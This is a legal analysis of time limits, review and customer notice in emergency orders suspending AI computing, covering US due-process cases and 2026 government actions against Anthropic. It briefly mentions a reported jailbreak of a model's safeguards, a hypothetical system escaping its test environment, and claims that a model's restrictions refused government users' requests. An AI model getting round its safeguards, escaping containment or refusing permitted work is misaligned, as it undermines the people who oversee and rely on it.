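# Time limits, review and customer notice in emergency orders to suspend AI computing

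## What a compute suspension order does, and what fair procedure requires

A compute suspension order is an order from a government agency or a court to immediately stop an artificial intelligence workload, slow it down or cut off access to it. "Compute" is the industry's word for processing power, most of which sits in data centres full of specialised chips. Officials might want such an order if someone were using a model to break into a power company's network, or if a system under test had escaped its test environment. The order takes effect before the people it harms have had a chance to respond. Lawyers call such a decision ex parte, meaning the decision-maker has heard only the side asking for the order.

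No US statute in force appears to deal specifically with compute suspension. But the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against models made by the AI company Anthropic, and a bill known as the AI Kill Switch Act, have made the procedure for suspending compute a practical matter. Most of the current law relevant to that procedure concerns other subjects, such as spoiled poultry, racehorses and nursing homes.

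### The parties and the three questions

A suspension order affects at least three parties besides the agency. The compute provider owns or runs the hardware. The developer built the model and usually serves it to users, often on hardware rented from a compute provider. Customers are those whose work depends on what the order stops, whether they rent machines from the provider or use the developer's model.

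Suppose a hospital uses a developer's model to sort medical scans, and the model runs in a rented data centre. An order to the compute provider stops both the model and the hospital's sorting, but only the provider receives the order. The provider may lose the fees on a few racks of machines, and it has reasons to stay on good terms with the agency. The developer may lose most of its income, and the hospital has a backlog and may not know why.

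Fair procedure for such an order depends on duration, review and notice. Duration covers how long the order may last and whether it has an automatic expiry, meaning it ends on a set date unless renewed. Review covers who may contest the order and how soon, usually at a post-suspension hearing held shortly after the order takes effect. A party may also ask for a stay, which pauses the order while a court or agency reviews it. Notice covers who must be told of the order and its reasons. A nondisclosure order, or gag order, forbids the company to tell its customers about the suspension order, while a delayed-notice rule lets the government keep them uninformed only until a set date or event.

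A strong rule on time limits, review or customer notice can offer little protection without the other two. A customer who does not know about an order cannot ask for a hearing, and a ten-day order may expire before any judge reads it.

### The constitutional minimum

The following discussion covers US law. Other legal systems, including those of the European Union and India, start from different texts and may reach different answers.

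The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth puts the same limit on the states. Courts first ask whether the person has a protected interest. If so, they decide how much process is required. Besides land and goods, property can include a licence, a disability benefit or a job, as long as the holder has a legitimate claim to it and not just a hope of keeping it.

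Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal limits on AI regulation, doubt that courts would find that a developer has a protected interest in developing a model that does not yet exist, although money already spent on it could support an argument. They advise legislators to state when the entitlement starts. Suspension orders mostly avoid this question because they stop models that are already running and earning money.

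The usual starting point for deciding how much process is due is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (Powell, 1976), a Supreme Court case about disability payments. In 1972 a state agency wrote to Eldridge that he no longer seemed to be disabled. He replied in writing, and the Social Security Administration then ended his benefits. He could have had a full hearing later, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one beforehand, as the Court had held for welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Writing for the Court, Powell ruled against him after weighing three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision together with the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

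Eldridge's private interest was only in uninterrupted payment, since he would get the arrears if he won. Disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on need. Powell did consider the length of a wrongful deprivation, and the wait from cutoff to final decision ran to more than a year, but this did not change the result. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge had lost his house to foreclosure and that the family was sleeping in one bed. A developer or customer under a suspension order is worse off than Eldridge in one respect, because nobody pays arrears for a week of stopped work unless the law provides compensation.

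Powell thought the risk of error was low because these cases depended mostly on doctors' reports, which a claimant can answer well enough on paper, and because Eldridge's representative could see the file. The parties put the share of decisions reversed on appeal at between 3.3 and 58.6 per cent, depending on what they counted. Powell gave the figures little weight and looked to the risk across the general run of cases. For AI workloads, that risk would depend on the kind of finding. Logs can settle whether a machine sent traffic to a given network. But a finding that a model is about to do something dangerous is a forecast, and a developer who knows the system may have a good answer to it that the agency has never heard.

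The government's interest in *Mathews* was largely in saving money and staff time, and Powell thought it fair to weigh both, along with the good-faith judgment of the officials who ran the programme. In a compute emergency, the government's main concern is the harm that could occur while it waits for a hearing, and the cost of the hearing itself hardly matters. If the danger is real, that harm could exceed anything at stake in a benefits case.

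In *Mathews*, Eldridge had received a letter with reasons and had answered it before his payments stopped. The dispute was over whether he should also have had an oral hearing with evidence first. Powell described the core of due process as notice of the case against a person and a chance to meet it. An agency that gives neither until the machines are off needs authority beyond *Mathews*.

### Acting first, hearing afterwards

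The U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908) supplies that authority. In October 1906, health inspectors told a Chicago cold-storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry for destruction, which they said had gone bad. The company refused, arguing that the city had to prove its case first and could wait because the poultry would keep for three months in cold storage. The Court held that a city may destroy dangerous food without a prior hearing, and that the legislature largely decides whether such cases are urgent enough to skip one. But the inspectors' finding did not bind the owner, who could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to prove that the food was unfit.

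The company did not own the poultry but stored goods for its customers, about $2 million worth on an average day, much as a cloud company holds other people's workloads. When it refused to give up the barrels, the inspectors shut down its entire business and let nothing in or out. The Court said this appeared to be "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". It did not decide the point, because the company's lawyer had chosen not to press it, but the remark is a useful early caution against closing a whole facility, such as a data centre, to reach one customer's property.

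Mark and Scher draw on the same case. They would normally expect a hearing before a regulator ends a developer's licence, but think a court would probably allow termination without one where a model poses imminent danger, since the danger from uncontrollable AI far exceeds that from diseased food. Their prediction seems sound, but their argument covers only part of the *Mathews* test, because the size of an alleged danger does not show how likely the agency is to be right about it. A later suit for damages can also recover the price of a barrel of poultry, whereas a suspension keeps doing harm every day until someone lifts it. The date of the hearing therefore matters much more for a suspension.

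The suspension of John Barchi, a racehorse trainer, raised the question of how soon a hearing must be held. In June 1976 a horse he trained finished second at Monticello Raceway in New York, and two days later officials told him that a urine test had found a drug in the horse. Barchi protested his innocence, and two lie-detector tests supported him, but the state racing board's steward suspended him for 15 days. State law entitled him to a hearing but set no date for it, gave the board up to 30 days after the hearing to decide, and kept the suspension in force in the meantime.

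In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a horse trainer's 15-day suspension without a prior hearing because an expert's test result gave the state probable cause for an interim measure. But the Court found the procedure after the suspension unconstitutional. A trainer in Barchi's position was as likely as not to serve all 15 days before the state had to prove anything, and the state had offered no reason for delay. The Constitution required a hearing that would begin and end "without appreciable delay". Barchi had also had 16 days between the accusation and the suspension to give investigators his side, an opportunity the target of an ex parte compute order would not have.

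An agency that wanted more time would cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, had suspended the president of a small Iowa bank by ex parte order after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. The statute gave him a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within 60 days of the hearing, for a total of 90 days at most. The FDIC had scheduled his hearing for 19 days after his request and said it could decide within another 30. The justices unanimously held that even the full 90 days would not always be too long. Courts should consider the private interest and the harm delay does to it, the government's reason for the delay, and the likelihood that the interim decision was mistaken.

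The Court relied heavily on that last consideration in *Mallen*. A grand jury, independent of the FDIC, had already found probable cause of a serious crime, and the indictment had done most of the damage to the banker's reputation. A compute order would normally have no comparable independent finding behind it unless the law required officials to show their evidence to a judge first. Without such a check, 90 days looks like a poor benchmark for a business that may lose its customers in one week, and Barchi's case is the closer match.

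The 90-day limit also applied only to review. It ran from the banker's request, and the suspension itself lasted until the criminal case ended or the FDIC lifted it. The suspension in *Barry*, by contrast, had a fixed and rather short term, but that did not make it constitutional. A legislature that capped compute orders at 14 days and promised a hearing within 30 would repeat New York's mistake, because an order could expire before the hearing. A court might, however, be more forgiving of a purely protective measure than of one that also served as a penalty.

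### Whether customers have a right to be heard

So far, the person seeking a hearing has been either the target of the government's action or the company holding the goods the government wanted. Most people harmed by a compute suspension would be neither, and the leading case on their position is unfavorable to them.

In May 1977 the federal Department of Health, Education, and Welfare told Town Court, a 198-bed nursing home in Philadelphia, that it had failed seven of the eighteen conditions for public funding and that payments would stop in July. Pennsylvania did the same. Six residents sued along with the home, arguing that they should have a hearing first because closure would force them to move, with serious and possibly fatal effects on frail people. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980) the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that some residents might suffer badly, but held that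 they had no constitutional right to a hearing because the government had acted against the home and the harm to them was "indirect and incidental". The residents also kept their benefits, which they could spend at any home that qualified.

The Court illustrated the distinction with electricity and gas customers. An earlier case had established that a public utility's customer has a right to a hearing over a disputed bill before the utility cuts off the supply. But if the utility cuts off a nursing home for not paying, the residents have no such right, even if the home has to close.

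Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but called the reasoning "simplistic and unsatisfactory". He wrote that a basic purpose of withdrawing approval from a home is to make its residents leave, so it is odd to call their leaving incidental. He preferred to ask whether the home had the opportunity and the incentive to make the residents' arguments for them, whether the decision affected a large group alike or singled somebody out, and whether the government had accused the residents of anything. At Town Court, all the answers weighed against a separate hearing. The majority said in a footnote that if the government acted against one person in order to punish or restrain another, the second person might have a right to some sort of hearing, even though the action affected them only indirectly.

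Whether a cloud tenant is entitled to a hearing depends on why the agency has gone to the compute provider. If the agency shuts the site because the provider's own security is so poor, the tenants are in much the same position as the residents in *O'Bannon*, and that case probably defeats their claim. If the agency orders the provider to switch off one tenant because of what that tenant is running, the provider is only the means of restraining the tenant, who is also the party accused. The provider has little reason to fight the order, since only one account is at stake. Both the footnote and Blackmun's questions then favour a hearing. *Mallen* also supports one. The property at issue there was a banker's working relationship with a private bank, which nobody disputed the Constitution protected from arbitrary government interference, and a contract for computing capacity is not obviously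 different.

Bystanders, the tenants whose work stops only because it shares hardware with the target, are harder to classify. If they can move to another provider, they resemble residents who can move to another home. If the order also locks up their data, the government is holding something of theirs, and it is much less convincing to call the harm indirect. People who only use a suspended model through the developer's service have the weakest claim, at least where a rival model will do the job.

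Going before a judge does not guarantee relief. Zetter (2009), in *Company Caught in Texas Data Center Raid Loses Suit Against FBI*, reported on Liquid Motors, which managed inventory for car dealers and lost its servers when the FBI raided a data centre in Texas. About 50 other companies also went offline. Liquid Motors asked a federal court for a temporary restraining order, a short order that keeps matters in place until a fuller hearing, to make the FBI return the servers, but the judge refused.

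*O'Bannon* sets only the constitutional minimum, and legislatures can give customers more protection. The Court noted that consulting residents might be sensible administration even where the Constitution did not require it. Customers can also be given notice when they have no right to a hearing. The letter that cut off Town Court's funding was sent two months before payments were due to end, and it directed the home to tell its Medicare patients, although the home had none when the suit began.

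## The June 2026 Commerce Department order against Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix software weaknesses under a programme called Project Glasswing. Three days later the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about both. Formally, the letter only required an export licence, but within five hours nobody outside the company could use either model.

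### Friday 12 June

The order arose from a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that Amazon's researchers found and reported to Anthropic. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the jailbreak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

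Anthropic had 90 minutes, but accounts differ on what for. Herrera and Nolan place the deadline before the formal order, which would make it a chance to respond. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) treats it as the time allowed for complying with the order. A person close to the company said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) that Anthropic had received no detailed concerns beforehand. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that Anthropic had refused. Even if he is right, the company had less than a day to make its case, compared with 16 days for Barchi, the racehorse trainer.

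Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes the main terms. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement covered people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some Anthropic employees. The letter explained how to apply for a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties, but it did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

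Those terms did not bar Americans in the United States from using Fable 5. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, and they were offline by 10 p.m. An order can therefore affect far more people than its wording covers if the recipient cannot apply it selectively. An agency could find out whether a company can do so by talking to it first, even for an hour.

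### How the order ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June to negotiate. Herrera and Nolan reported that by Tuesday the talks had stalled, with the controls still in place.

Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June, in a second letter that allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026), a short list of users the government had approved. The exemption also covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Fable 5, which had more safeguards than Mythos 5, remained under the original restriction, so the public still had to wait for it.

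On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that users regained Fable 5 on 1 July, though some accounts give the date as 30 June. Mythos 5 returned in stages. A set of US organisations regained it after the 26 June approval, and on 1 July Anthropic announced that access to both models was restored. Some of the remaining Glasswing partners may have waited longer, because on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to them, both in the US and abroad.

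The controls ended after 18 days because the two sides reached an understanding. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed the company's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. He also reserved Commerce's right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm represented a customer that sued over the order, but the passages it quotes support its reading.

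No court appears to have ruled on the order. The only known challenge came from Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers. It sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after the order, asking the judge to set the order aside and saying it would seek an injunction. The order ended a week later, and Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Federal courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has already ended, if it was too short to litigate and is likely to recur, but someone has to continue the case, and a company whose service has been restored has little reason to pay for that.

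### What customers were told, and what they lost

Commerce wrote to Anthropic but did not publish the letter, and customers learned of the order from the companies that served them. Anthropic posted a notice on its status page at 8:50 p.m. Eastern, about three and a half hours after receiving the letter, with a link to its public statement. The monitoring site IsDown preserved the notice in *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which resells Anthropic's models, told its customers at what seems to have been 9:26 p.m. that Anthropic had asked for access to end for all users in all regions because of a government export directive. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves that notice.

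That was quick, and customers learned nearly as much about the reasons as Anthropic knew, but this was because Anthropic chose to tell them. The company publicly disagreed with the order and had strong commercial reasons to explain the outage. A compute provider that had cut off a single tenant might have told the tenant much less. Spencer Fane advises business customers to have their contracts require notice of such letters, because the government's procedure included no notice to customers.

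The losses are harder to establish because most of the public information comes from Legion's complaint, which no judge tested. Legion is American, but its software team includes Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and that it could not regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the complaint also asserted a contractual right to use Fable 5. Such a right could count as a protected interest in a due process claim. However, Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, kept running throughout and were probably an adequate substitute for many customers for two or three weeks.

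Glasswing members had a different complaint. Around 200 firms had been using Mythos models to find software flaws before attackers did, and they had to continue without Mythos 5 while the order lasted. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. The order was meant to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, but it interrupted some of the people working to prevent them. They could have told Commerce this beforehand, but it did not ask them.

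Customers got back a slightly different product, with a new classifier that Anthropic acknowledged would wrongly flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. People who used Fable 5 through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft also had to wait for Anthropic to restore it there, which the company said it would do "as quickly as possible" without giving a date.

### The letter that imposes a licence requirement

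Export lawyers call Lutnick's letter an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs Commerce's export controls, normally changes its rules by publishing the changes. It can also inform one company directly that it now needs a licence to export something it could previously export without one, and the requirement applies at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about dealings with particular buyers in China. Commerce does not publish these letters, and it had not previously applied one to every foreigner in the world.

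The letter relied on two provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS reviews applications for these licences under a presumption of denial.

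The regulation contains no expiry date, no right to a hearing and no deadline by which BIS must reconsider. Lutnick's letter set no end date either, so the "interim" control ran until further notice. Part 756 of the export regulations allows a person directly harmed by a BIS action to appeal to the Under Secretary who heads the bureau. But it requires only a decision within a reasonable time, and the action normally stays in force during the appeal. An appeal in this case would also have required the Under Secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, to review a letter from his own superior.

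The Commerce Department's letter received little outside scrutiny before it was sent. Kessler told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which help to review licence applications, had not formally reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked for that evaluation in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether the company had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, what would get the order lifted, and who would decide. A well-drafted suspension order would answer most of those questions in its text.

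### How far a court could have reviewed it

Most people who sue a federal agency rely on the Administrative Procedure Act. It requires public notice and comment for many new rules, sets out how formal hearings work, and lets courts grant stays and strike down agency decisions that are arbitrary or unsupported by evidence.

Section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code, reproduced in Justia's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts the government's functions under the Export Control Reform Act from the rulemaking, hearing and judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, except in two cases concerning civil penalties. A company can therefore insist on a formal hearing if BIS wants to fine it for exporting without a licence, but not if it loses its main product to a new licence requirement.

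A challenger can still argue that the order violates the Constitution, including on due process grounds under *Mathews* and *Barry*, or that the agency had no power to issue it. The second argument is narrow. In *Federal Express Corporation v. Department of Commerce* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a challenger under the Export Control Reform Act must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers, not just that it made an ordinary misreading of the statute. The same court would have heard any appeal by Legion.

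Legion still had a reasonable argument. Export law covers the transfer of technology, and a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. It also cites a pending bill to extend the law to remote access, which Congress would hardly need if Commerce already had the power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* takes a similar view and calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. He thought the legal framework at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, but found it hard to stretch that reasoning to a ban on all foreign access. A challenger who has to show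 a plain excess of power may not succeed by showing only that the legal basis is uncertain.

Winning that argument would not have resolved the factual dispute either. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic said it exposed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other companies' models could also find. Experts tested these claims over the following two weeks. Anthropic reported that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong. Anthropic's reports of these results do not prove that officials were wrong to worry on 12 June, but they suggest that the risk of error, the second factor in *Mathews*, was considerable and that a quick technical check would have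 reduced it.

### The same agency's temporary denial orders

Commerce has another emergency power that requires much more procedure. Under 15 C.F.R. 766.24, it can issue a temporary denial order, which bars a person or company from taking part in some or all exports from the United States. Commerce can also issue this order ex parte, but the official who signs it must find that it is necessary in the public interest to prevent an imminent violation of export law. The order must describe that violation and explain why the target received no notice.

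A temporary denial order lasts at most 180 days. To renew it, BIS must apply in writing at least 20 days before it expires, and the target may file an opposition. Each renewal can last another 180 days, or up to a year if there is a pattern of continuing violations. The target may appeal to an administrative law judge at any time. The judge has 10 working days to recommend a decision, and the Under Secretary then has five working days to make it.

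Commerce probably could not have used this power against Anthropic, because the company was not about to break any export rule before Lutnick's letter created a new one. Still, a company suspected of an imminent violation gets written findings, an end date and a timetable for appeal. Anthropic was accused of nothing unlawful and got none of these. The department evidently can work under such rules in urgent cases.

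The temporary denial order is too slow to be a model for compute orders, though. An appeal could take three weeks, longer than the whole Anthropic episode, and 180 days without a product could ruin a developer. The 180-day maximum also does not by itself end an order, because BIS can renew it. BIS first issued a temporary denial order against the Iranian airline Mahan Air in 2008 and was still renewing it more than 15 years later. For each renewal, however, officials have to reconsider the order and put their reasons in writing again.

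### Proposals for a defined process

Three days after the order, Rozenshtein argued that Congress must supply "meaningful standards and a defined process" if the government is going to switch advanced models on and off as national security assets. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but its statement of 12 June asked for a transparent process, set out in statute and based on technical facts. The company had an obvious interest in such a process by then, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published much the same view earlier in the month.

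Rasser (2026) makes a more detailed proposal in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, published in the national security magazine *War on the Rocks*. He wants Congress to create an independent agency that would review the security of advanced models and have its own emergency powers. If there were a credible and acute threat, the agency would carry out a 72-hour review and could then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to publish a written determination within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. Courts could review the result, and the government would bear the burden of proof throughout.

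Rasser also wants remedies to match the danger. A narrow jailbreak might call for a repair and closer monitoring, with shutdowns reserved for the gravest cases. That might have made more difference in June than his deadlines, because Commerce could have kept both models offline for the same 18 days within his 30-day limit, provided the first review supported it. His plan offers customers little beyond unclassified findings they could read afterwards. Its three days of review before any order would be far too long if someone were already using a model to attack a power grid.

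He anticipates the objection that nobody can assess an advanced model in 72 hours when developers spend months on it. He answers that reviewers would only be checking one specific claim against test results they already held from before the model's release. This argument is persuasive for a model like Fable 5, which the government had helped test before launch, but it would not work for a private workload on rented machines, because no agency would have examined the workload before the emergency.

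## The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic and its review in two courts

The Commerce Department's June order ended before any court ruled on it, but judges reviewed another urgent national-security measure against Anthropic in 2026. In March the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated the company a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of military contracts. The designation restricted purchasing and did not stop any computing. Anthropic's model Claude kept running for other customers, and the military could go on using it for up to six months. The case is therefore weak evidence of the harm a suspension order would do, but it shows how fast federal courts move when a company contests a security measure already in force.

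The dispute began over Anthropic's contract terms, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Department wanted the right to "all lawful uses". On 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused. In a social media post on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was ordering the supply-chain designation and that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The formal papers followed the next week.

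### Two statutes with different procedures

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The older, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain the decision to congressional committees. The statute does not require him to tell the supplier beforehand. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) suggests that Congress left out this requirement because it mostly had foreign enemies in mind, who lack due process rights.

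The second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, dates from 2018 and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system. It gives the supplier considerably more procedural protection than the first. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) describes the normal sequence. The agency's chief acquisition and information officers jointly recommend action and assess the risk. The agency then notifies the supplier, normally with the information behind the recommendation, and the supplier has 30 days to respond. The agency head must wait until after these steps to decide, in writing, that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough.

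An agency head can postpone the notice and the 30-day response period if he determines that "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. He must still give notice and a chance to respond "as soon as practicable" after dealing with the urgent interest, but there is no fixed deadline for doing so. The supplier has 60 days from notification to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which is the only court that may review the action.

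Hegseth used this exception. Anthropic argued that it lets an agency head rearrange the steps only as far as the emergency demands. The company also doubted that there was an emergency. The Department had known about its usage limits for more than a year and planned to keep using Claude for months. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to the company about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". The Department could answer that it had to stop new dealings at once during a military conflict, even if removing Claude took longer. But that would hardly explain why it could not give Anthropic a few days to respond.

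### How long each court took

The dates below come mainly from the two courts' papers and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The day count starts when Anthropic received formal notice.

| Date (2026) | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | −5 | Trump and Hegseth announce the measures online |
| 3 March | −1 | Hegseth makes the formal determinations |
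| 4 March | 0 | Anthropic receives notice under both statutes |
| 9 March | 5 | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and petitions the D.C. Circuit |
| 11 March | 7 | Anthropic asks the D.C. Circuit for a stay |
| 26 March | 22 | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco grants a preliminary injunction |
| 8 April | 35 | The D.C. Circuit refuses a stay but speeds up the case |
| 19 May | 76 | The D.C. Circuit hears argument |
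| 27 August | 176 | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | 205 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the section 4713 designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | 223 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

Lin's injunction blocked the two online directives and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. It did not cover the section 4713 designation, so the Pentagon could still exclude the company. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

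Anthropic won the latest ruling in one court and lost in the other. Lin held in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and broken section 3252. In September two of the three D.C. Circuit judges rejected all of Anthropic's challenges under section 4713. By 20 November the full court had not said whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

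### Harm to the company against harm to the military

A court deciding whether to grant a stay considers whether the challenger has made a strong showing that it will win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would injure the other side, and where the public interest lies. When the other side is the government, the last two factors merge. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, a copy of the April order on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, shows how the judges applied the test.

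The judges declined to say who was likely to win. They called the questions, including what counts as an urgent national-security interest, "novel and difficult", and had found almost no precedent. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, since it could not recover lost income even if it won, but they considered the harm limited. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against forcing the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier of critical technology during a conflict, and denied the stay.

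Two weeks earlier Lin had reached the opposite result, partly because the directives before her were broader. They covered every federal agency and, as written, all business between Anthropic and military contractors. Anthropic estimated that they threatened several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue. Her injunction also burdened the government less than the D.C. Circuit thought a stay would, because it did not require the Department to use Claude and left officials free to change suppliers by ordinary lawful means.

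A judge asked to stay a compute suspension would find the same compromise harder. A stay would let the workload restart, and if the agency was right about the danger, the damage might follow within minutes. A court that reasoned as the D.C. Circuit did in April would probably refuse without deciding whether the order was lawful. Developers could easily show irreparable harm and still be denied a stay. The order would then remain in force until the court ruled on the merits, so the date of that ruling matters more than the right to ask for a stay.

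The April order also gave no separate weight to customers' interests. That may be reasonable in a case about purchasing, but an order to suspend computing could stop a hospital's work as well as a developer's income. Customers' losses belong in the public-interest part of the test, and someone would have to present them to the judge.

### Why the final rulings diverged

Both courts considered whether the Department could trust Claude to work when needed. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memorandum by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had undisputed evidence that this was impossible, because Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has installed it. The Department also tests each new version before use. By the summer the government no longer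 defended the original claim and relied instead on the risk of hidden flaws in future versions. Lin concluded that Anthropic could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if the Department had asked. Under the *Mathews* test, that conclusion is very direct evidence of the value of a prior hearing.

She also found weaknesses in the Department's internal checks. Its regulations called for the Under Secretary for Intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did the assessment while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Hegseth had declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, yet the record contained no discussion of any. Requiring a written finding does not protect anyone if an official can meet the requirement by copying the words of the statute.

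In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority found ample support for the Department's doubts, whether or not Anthropic could reach an installed model. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude before delivering it, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a current overseas operation. The wording of section 4713 supported the majority's conclusion, because "any person" is a much wider category than "an adversary". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of this reading and that Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

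The judges also disagreed about when the government must hear from a company. Lin held that it must do so before acting unless it shows urgency, and that a general appeal to national security does not meet that test. She accepted that the government could lawfully make many designations under section 3252 without a prior hearing. The D.C. Circuit majority thought it was enough that the Department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then let the company respond.

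On the substance, the majority has a point that a military customer may reasonably reject a product that might refuse an order. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a similar criticism of Lin's decision, though he had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case. Lin's ruling is more convincing on procedure, because the government had time to listen and its main factual claim proved wrong once the workings of the product were explained. A true compute emergency might not leave that time, in which case the relevant approach would be the D.C. Circuit's, with prompt reasons and a prompt chance to reply.

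### What a company may see of the evidence

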